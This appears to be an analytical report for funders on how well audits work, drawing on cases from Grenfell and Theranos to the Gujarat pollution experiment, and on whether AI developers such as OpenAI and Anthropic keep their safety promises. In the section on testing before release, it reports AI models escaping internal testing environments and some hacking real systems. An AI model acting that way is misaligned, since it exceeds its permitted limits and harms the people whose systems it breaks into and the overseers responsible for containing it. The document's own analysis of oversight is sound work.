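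Testing a physical sample isn't enough if the manufacturer controls the sample. Before the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, the insulation maker Celotex added fire-resistant boards to the wall it submitted for a fire test and didn't mention them in its marketing. The public inquiry called this dishonest. An AI developer could do something similar by giving testers a model with stricter filters than its customers get.

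### What investors checked at Theranos and FTX

Venture investors do their own checking, called due diligence. They have their own money at stake and can refuse to invest until they see evidence, though they aren't independent third parties. In a survey of venture capitalists that Paul Gompers and colleagues published in 2020, the average firm spent 118 hours on due diligence per deal and called ten references, but nobody knows how many frauds this catches.

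Theranos raised more than $700 million for a machine that supposedly ran a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, the company told investors to expect over $100 million in revenue for 2014, but its actual revenue was a little over $100,000. At the trial of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, jurors saw reports praising the technology under the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer hadn't written them, and Holmes testified that she had added the logo herself. A Pfizer scientist testified that he had recommended against working with Theranos.

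Theranos's investors could have exposed the deception with one phone call to Pfizer. But a representative of the DeVos family, which invested $100 million, testified that her team had been careful not to upset Elizabeth Holmes in case she withdrew the invitation to invest. Former employees and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter exposed the company in 2015, and federal laboratory inspectors then confirmed serious problems. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

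The case of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised about $1.8 billion, is more worrying because some investors did look carefully. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, said it had spent eight months on due diligence and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. It lost its entire $275 million investment. Customers' deposits had been flowing to Alameda, a trading firm also owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX's code secretly exempted Alameda from the limits on other customers.

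Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm lost $278 million on FTX, testified that he hadn't known about Alameda's special treatment. He had worried that FTX had no proper board of directors but invested anyway. The SEC later accused one of FTX's auditors, Prager Metis, of failing to understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda, and the firm settled without admitting fault. FTX's collapse began in November 2022 after the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet.

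Competition to invest weakened the checks in both cases. Funders of leading AI developers may face the same pressure, since a developer with many willing investors can turn away one who asks for too much.

### Why no single success rate exists

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. As Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". The disasters at Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza show that audited factories can be deadly. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many factories auditors passed, and how many of those were dangerous but never burned or collapsed.

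Successes are even harder to count. A finance director who expects an audit may decide not to invent revenue, and a factory owner may unlock the exits before an inspection and leave them unlocked. Neither decision leaves a record, so an estimate based only on what auditors catch will miss much of the good they do. This may be why companies and governments keep paying for audits despite the low detection rates.

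Auditors also promise less than the public believes, a difference accountants call the expectations gap. Even the reasonable assurance that financial auditors offer is not a guarantee that nobody committed fraud. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They argue that AI auditors should either say openly that they haven't ruled out some kinds of deception or get the unusually deep access needed to look for them.

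Planting faults is one way to measure how often a checker misses them. In 2010 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented 20 products and applied for Energy Star, a government label for energy-efficient goods. Fifteen received the label, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. Energy Star was relying largely on what manufacturers reported, and the government then began requiring tests by independent laboratories. With the developer's agreement, a funder could try a small version of this with an AI auditor by hiding a few known faults in a set of test records and counting how many the auditor finds.

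### What the better cases share

The more successful checks tend to involve something physical that a second person can measure. Cookstove credits are a good example because projects measured fuel use in different ways. Most relied partly on surveys, in which people may tell the interviewer what they think the project wants to hear. In a randomised trial of one stove project in India, 40% of the households that received a new stove also kept using the old one, and the new stoves didn't significantly reduce wood use. Probst and colleagues report that the only method that meters stove or fuel use directly carried the lowest risk of excess credits.

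Incentives can reward the wrong behavior even when results are measured accurately. Factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and SF₆ could measure the gases well, but some produced more so that they could destroy more. An AI developer that receives a grant for each dangerous flaw it fixes might similarly take less care to avoid creating flaws.

Repeat checks help because conditions change after an inspector leaves. UL's factory visits and the Accord's follow-up inspections were designed to catch such changes. AI models change much faster than factories, so a funder should ask which version an auditor examined and whether the developer has altered it since.

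Penalties matter too. A factory that ignored the Accord's engineers could lose its customers, and a manufacturer that fails a UL test may lose access to shops. By contrast, an auditor who exposed a fraud at a large US company mostly risked losing the client.

This does not prove that measurement, repetition or penalties caused the better results, because the successful cases usually had several of these features and differed in many other ways. There is stronger evidence on the effect of who chooses and pays the checker, from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and from research on factory inspectors.

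## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

In most industries, a company hires and pays its own auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's fee. Researchers and the pollution regulator in Gujarat tested how much this matters by changing the audit rules for about half of a group of factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, the plant hires an audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the regulator.

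The system's rules barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

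In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system with four changes, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
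- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

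The engineers also visited a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings at these plants falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

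Pollution also fell under the new system. About six months after the last audits, plants in that system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than plants in the comparison group. Several extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. But the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

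Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It warned of closure or had the plant's utilities cut off over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants risked severe punishment. A funder who would keep paying a developer whatever the audit found should expect the developer to change little.

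### Which of the four changes worked?

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they introduced all of them together. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without doing a better job. Repeat checks would do less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

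There are some hints about the separate effects. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the pay made them more honest. But the pay began for all of these auditors at the same time, so something else might have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors outside the new system became more accurate after the engineers rechecked one of their plants.

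A foundation that paid for an AI audit but let the developer pick the auditor would copy only one of the four changes made in Gujarat, and nobody knows whether that change would work alone. The repeat checks would also be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take the same reading from the same chimney. An AI auditor's judgement that a risk is low can't be remeasured in this way, but a second team could rerun the tests it relies on if the developer had kept the version of the model that was tested.

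### Factory auditors report less when the factory pays

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods paid (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap.

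This effect looks small beside the one in Gujarat. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories that paid probably hadn't chosen the auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. But one study counted violations and the other counted false readings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Who was on the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. All-female teams reported about 5% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors with more in-house training also reported more, while graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Short and colleagues had no independent measure of factory conditions, so they couldn't tell which teams were right. Still, auditors seem more likely to miss violations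 than to invent them.

Auditors have told Human Rights Watch that they were asked to delete findings, or to share the serious ones orally or in separate emails instead of in the report. A funder who receives only the final report of an AI audit could miss the same kind of information.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Researchers can therefore use the four years in between to compare an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors.

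*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

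Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall argues that a contract between the agency and the issuer should help the agency get private information. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the company.

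Bonsall's finding is a reason to let AI developers pay the auditor, since an auditor depends on the developer for almost all of its evidence. An auditor chosen by someone else may be more willing to criticise the developer but see less of the evidence, unless a contract or a law guarantees its access.

The problem was much worse with mortgage securities, which banks made by bundling home loans. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how a bank that couldn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. According to the official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

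Payment was one cause, but the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Research by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that this mistake doesn't explain everything. At one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented staff who issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

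Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflated them, but doubts that ending issuers' payments alone would make them accurate. An agency that no longer has to please issuers still needs a reason to work carefully. In Gujarat, the repeat checks and pay for accuracy gave auditors that reason.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

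*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings from 1997 to 2007, cites research showing that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. This counts against a common-sense defence of the auditee-pays model. As the study describes it, the defence is that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' trust that it wouldn't risk losing that trust to please one client.

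Reputation can also make audits less reliable, because if plants want lenient auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but that incentive clearly wasn't enough to keep most reports honest. Arthur Andersen also approved Enron's accounts despite being a famous firm.

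Reputation may be an even weaker check on AI auditors, because a wrong judgement about a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for years and there are few large developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would exceed both thresholds, since each client would provide 20%.

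### Who else could pay for AI audits?

AI evaluators are currently funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. Kalkar and colleagues, however, recommend a compulsory levy on AI companies.

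| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Attraction | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The developer | It has agreed to the audit, so it may share more | It can shop for a lenient auditor |
| An insurer | The insurer | It loses money if it underestimates the risk | It cares only about losses it covers |
| All developers, through a levy | A separate administrator | No auditor needs one developer's approval | It probably needs a law |
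| A regulator's pool | The regulator | It may be able to compel access | Politicians can cut its budget or lean on it |
| Funders jointly | The funders or their appointee | It can start without a law | Some funders may own shares |

Insurers seem likely to benefit from accurate audits, but only for losses up to the limit of their policies. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to pay for an audit to distinguish those risks. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary risks from using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

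Under the levy that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an administrator independent of both developers and auditors would collect the fees and assign the work. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. It would pay auditors for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A developer could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest, but couldn't pick the replacement.

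A voluntary version would be easier to start but less secure. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board still depends on the company to add money to the trust.

One party can also choose the auditor while another pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. A similar arrangement for AI would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor and would not require a new source of funding.

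Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations probably employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, it may be better to assign the same auditor for several years. Longer assignments would have a drawback if AI auditors become more lenient with familiar clients, as factory auditors seem to.

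Changing who pays for the audit also does little good if the auditor earns more from the developer in other ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants warned against organisations selling services to developers and later auditing them.

### Is an auditor independent if a funder pays?

How much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor depends largely on what the funder owns. Suppose a venture fund has a $200 million stake in a developer and pays $1 million for an audit. If the auditor publishes a finding that cuts the developer's value by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, so an auditor who wants more work from the fund has a reason not to publish it.

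Some evidence suggests that this kind of conflict affects ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which the paying client's investment position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

An auditor's shareholders can also matter. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies' bonds more favourably than S&P did when Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments in those companies. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment, and better information didn't explain it.

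A fund's interests also change when it invests. Before investing, it wants to hear bad news because it can walk away or negotiate a lower price. Afterwards, it still wants to hear it privately but may not want potential buyers of its stake to find out. Other funders should therefore trust an audit more if a shareholder commissioned it before investing, especially if the auditor had the right to publish whatever it found.

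Paying jointly doesn't remove the conflict of interest if all the funders own shares, since they would all lose from a bad finding. Including donors with no stake and letting someone outside the group choose the auditor would help more. Auditors may own shares too, because many AI experts have worked for developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

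### Who would check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit inspector. The new body would set standards, accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Its board would need many members from outside AI and auditing so that neither industry could control it.

Inspectors can check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. If they repeat even a random 20% of audits, an auditor who invents the results of three has a 49% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8³). Because there are so few large AI developers, inspectors might be able to repeat a much larger share.

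Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a random selection of audits, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new assignments. They also suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' routine work so evaluators don't know when someone is checking them.

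Most of the legal framework for independent audits of AI developers doesn't exist yet. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets a state agency recognise qualified verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, by auditors "financially independent" of the developers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Illinois law doesn't specify who would approve those auditors.

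An official inspector can also become weaker, and critics suspect this has happened to the PCAOB since its budget cuts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public research on the quality of AI audits, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A funder could test this on a small scale by giving two auditors the same records and comparing their conclusions before either sees the other's.

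## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

A funder who can't yet commission a reliable audit can at least look at how well developers have kept their earlier promises. The most thorough check so far covers the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, 15 of them in 2023.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

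The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief could use these to run the model without safeguards. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the 11 also do little model training of their own.

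The scores can also be too high. "Advance AI safety research" was a single indicator, so a company could earn the point with a programme of any size. The researchers excluded press reports, so reported evidence that a company had cut corners couldn't lower its score. The study also couldn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories had made these commitments only for models more powerful than any then on the market.

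The next big set of promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise is much easier to check, because a funder can simply see whether the document exists. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework that Stelling and colleagues could score. Mistral and Z.ai still lacked a full one in July 2026. xAI published a draft in time for Paris, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and released it that August.

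### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. They also said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%.

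The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it could amount to far less than 20% of the company's supply over the four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units a year when it made the pledge, and its supply then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 1,500 units (100 + 200 + 400 + 800). Someone who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect safety research to get 300 of them. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, safety research would get 80, or about 5% of the supply. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, safety research would get a little over 1%.

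Three records would have shown whether OpenAI kept its July 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research: a list of its computing contracts at the time, usage logs showing which team ran what, and a written rule for which work counted toward the pledge. OpenAI had the first two, but according to Fortune, the third didn't exist. A funder in 2023 could have asked for the rule before giving any weight to the promised amount.

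OpenAI could argue that the pledge is still open, because the four years run until July 2027 and it moved the team's work to other groups. That defence would be weak, since OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power, but outsiders can't prove a breach.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework has changed more openly. The company publishes every version with a list of changes, so anyone can compare them.

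| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | What could release it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities | A new version of the policy |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for a model | A rival reaching the same danger level without similar safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Competitors behaving differently, or too little evidence about them |
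| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, plus a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains an easily overlooked exception, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival went ahead without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. A funder who read the whole policy in 2025 would have known that the promise already depended partly on what competitors did.

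Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two situations in which the company will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate its research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Neither applies if even one careless rival is close behind. That is likely, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

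Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace is serious. But Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for it. A commitment to stop regardless of rivals matters most when rivals don't stop, and critics can also reply that Anthropic had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise.

In the Seoul commitments, Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments still listed the policy among the ways it was meeting them. It's hard to see how a policy that makes a pause depend on competitors satisfies that promise, although Anthropic also cites a separate framework that it wrote to comply with the law.

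A developer can also weaken a promise by changing its definitions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one test for automated research was whether AI progress had reached double the rate expected without AI's help. Version 3.4 also requires progress to reach double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate, that counts as a doubling under Version 3.1 but not under Version 3.4. Anthropic discussed this case in its list of changes and explained that the threshold was meant to capture self-reinforcing progress, which has "proven difficult to operationalize".

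The reason is plausible, but the change affects when the promises to delay apply, and that may matter soon. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help.

The timing of an earlier change looks worse. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced it was applying the standard to a model for the first time. AI Lab Watch presumed that Anthropic couldn't have met the old version. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't warrant protection against such insiders. A funder would need Anthropic's security assessments from that month to know which explanation is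 right.

Anthropic has kept some of the newer promises. It published a promised risk report in August 2026. It also set a goal of finding ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The result is specific and dated, but Anthropic assessed its own performance.

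### Promises to test before release

Most leading developers promise to test models before releasing them. Critics usually complain that the tests were rushed, that outsiders came in too late, or that nobody could see the results. They seldom claim that a developer ran no tests.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were done. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. Both accounts are consistent with a promise to test before release, so a funder has good reason to want a minimum testing period in writing.

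Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelling the release experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told *TIME* that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after release. Whether this broke a promise is debatable, because the signatories had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

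xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report, in July 2025, is harder to defend. In August, as *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes, xAI announced that the model might have dangerous biological and chemical abilities and needed safeguards. Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had known this in July. It said it had installed filters but not how good they were, and the model still answered direct questions about making the nerve gas sarin, which may or may not have been intended.

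Google DeepMind also disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards that summer, while OpenAI and especially Anthropic published reasonable evidence that theirs were fairly robust. The four companies made similar claims, but the evidence they published varied widely.

Even a developer that keeps this promise may cause harm before releasing a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments during the summer of 2026, and that some hacked real systems. A funder worried about such accidents also needs a promise about internal use.

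### What insiders have said

Employees see records that funders don't. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

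Robinson's job makes this testimony especially relevant to anyone who relies on those reports. But "broken" is a judgement that no document would confirm or refute. Leike's complaint about computing power was more useful to a funder because someone could ask for a record to check it.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Axios gave no count, so "many" could be a small minority. Still, employees who own shares have a financial reason to say that the models can be released safely, which makes these doubts somewhat more credible.

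In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their account supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral commitment, and is also a reason to doubt any developer that still promises to stop alone.

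How much insiders can say depends on their contracts and the law. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise it and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped those terms. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. Its board gets a quarterly update on these reports, so a funder with a board contact could ask how many reports it has received.

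California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to funders, so funders shouldn't expect to be the first to hear about a danger.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock offering, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more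 than 1,000 signatories within a week.

The list of signatories is unusually broad and includes the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Some signatories run or founded other AI companies and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers. The number of names shows how widely people hold the view, but few of them can have seen Anthropic's internal records.

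A funder can check parts of the accusation. Anthropic's own policy shows that it weakened its pause commitment. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new version with its reasons. The accusation's final verdict is a claim about outcomes, which is as hard to confirm as Anthropic's own statement that its risks are low.

Anthropic's fullest defence is an essay its chief executive published twelve days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the industry starts a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He admits a real tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field. He also claims that Anthropic has often "given up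 revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026) accepts only part of that in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and sometimes has little choice.

### How much is a six-week delay worth?

Actions that require sacrifice are usually better evidence of intent than words, because a developer that cared little about safety wouldn't take them. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which could grow if progress is disappointing. Nolan reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Separately, Anthropic had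 paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and some news coverage conflated this pause with the training delay.

Anthropic had taken a similar step before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had stopped some training for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. That pause is weaker evidence of intent, because public incidents put pressure on a company to act.

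Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" in an industry where rivals are so close. But Anthropic kept doing research during the delay and could presumably use the idle chips for other work. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, though other news may have contributed, including rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. If investors do reward such delays, a developer that cared only about its share price would announce them too, so funders could infer less about intent from them.

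*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The figure is small because the rest of the research continues.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The same forecasters estimate that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a 37-day delay for superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's model,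 so their result isn't independent support. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer almost indescribably inadequate.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was to make its next model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks of work by a hundred extra people might contribute a lot to that aim. A funder could ask in January which security and alignment problems the company had set out to fix, and which it had fixed before training began. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice for safety, but very weak evidence that it would accept a pause long enough to lose its competitive position.

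### Broken promises and revised ones

A developer breaks a promise if it fails to keep it while the promise is still in force, and revises it if it openly withdraws or changes it first. By these definitions, xAI broke a promise when it missed its deadline, OpenAI probably broke its compute pledge, and Anthropic revised its pause commitment.

A funder who relied on a broken promise was misled, often without knowing it. Someone who backed OpenAI in late 2023 because of its 20% computing pledge could not have learned from public documents that the team was short of computing power, and found out only when the team's leaders left. After a broken promise, it makes sense to give less weight to the developer's other unsupported claims, especially those about resources.

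Revising a promise openly is more honest, but the funder can still lose what it paid for. Suppose a foundation made a grant in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped that promise, and the grant would already have been spent. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so the foundation might get no warning. The board approves changes after consulting the company's trust, and funders have no say. Unlike a grantmaker, an investor could at least try to sell its stake.

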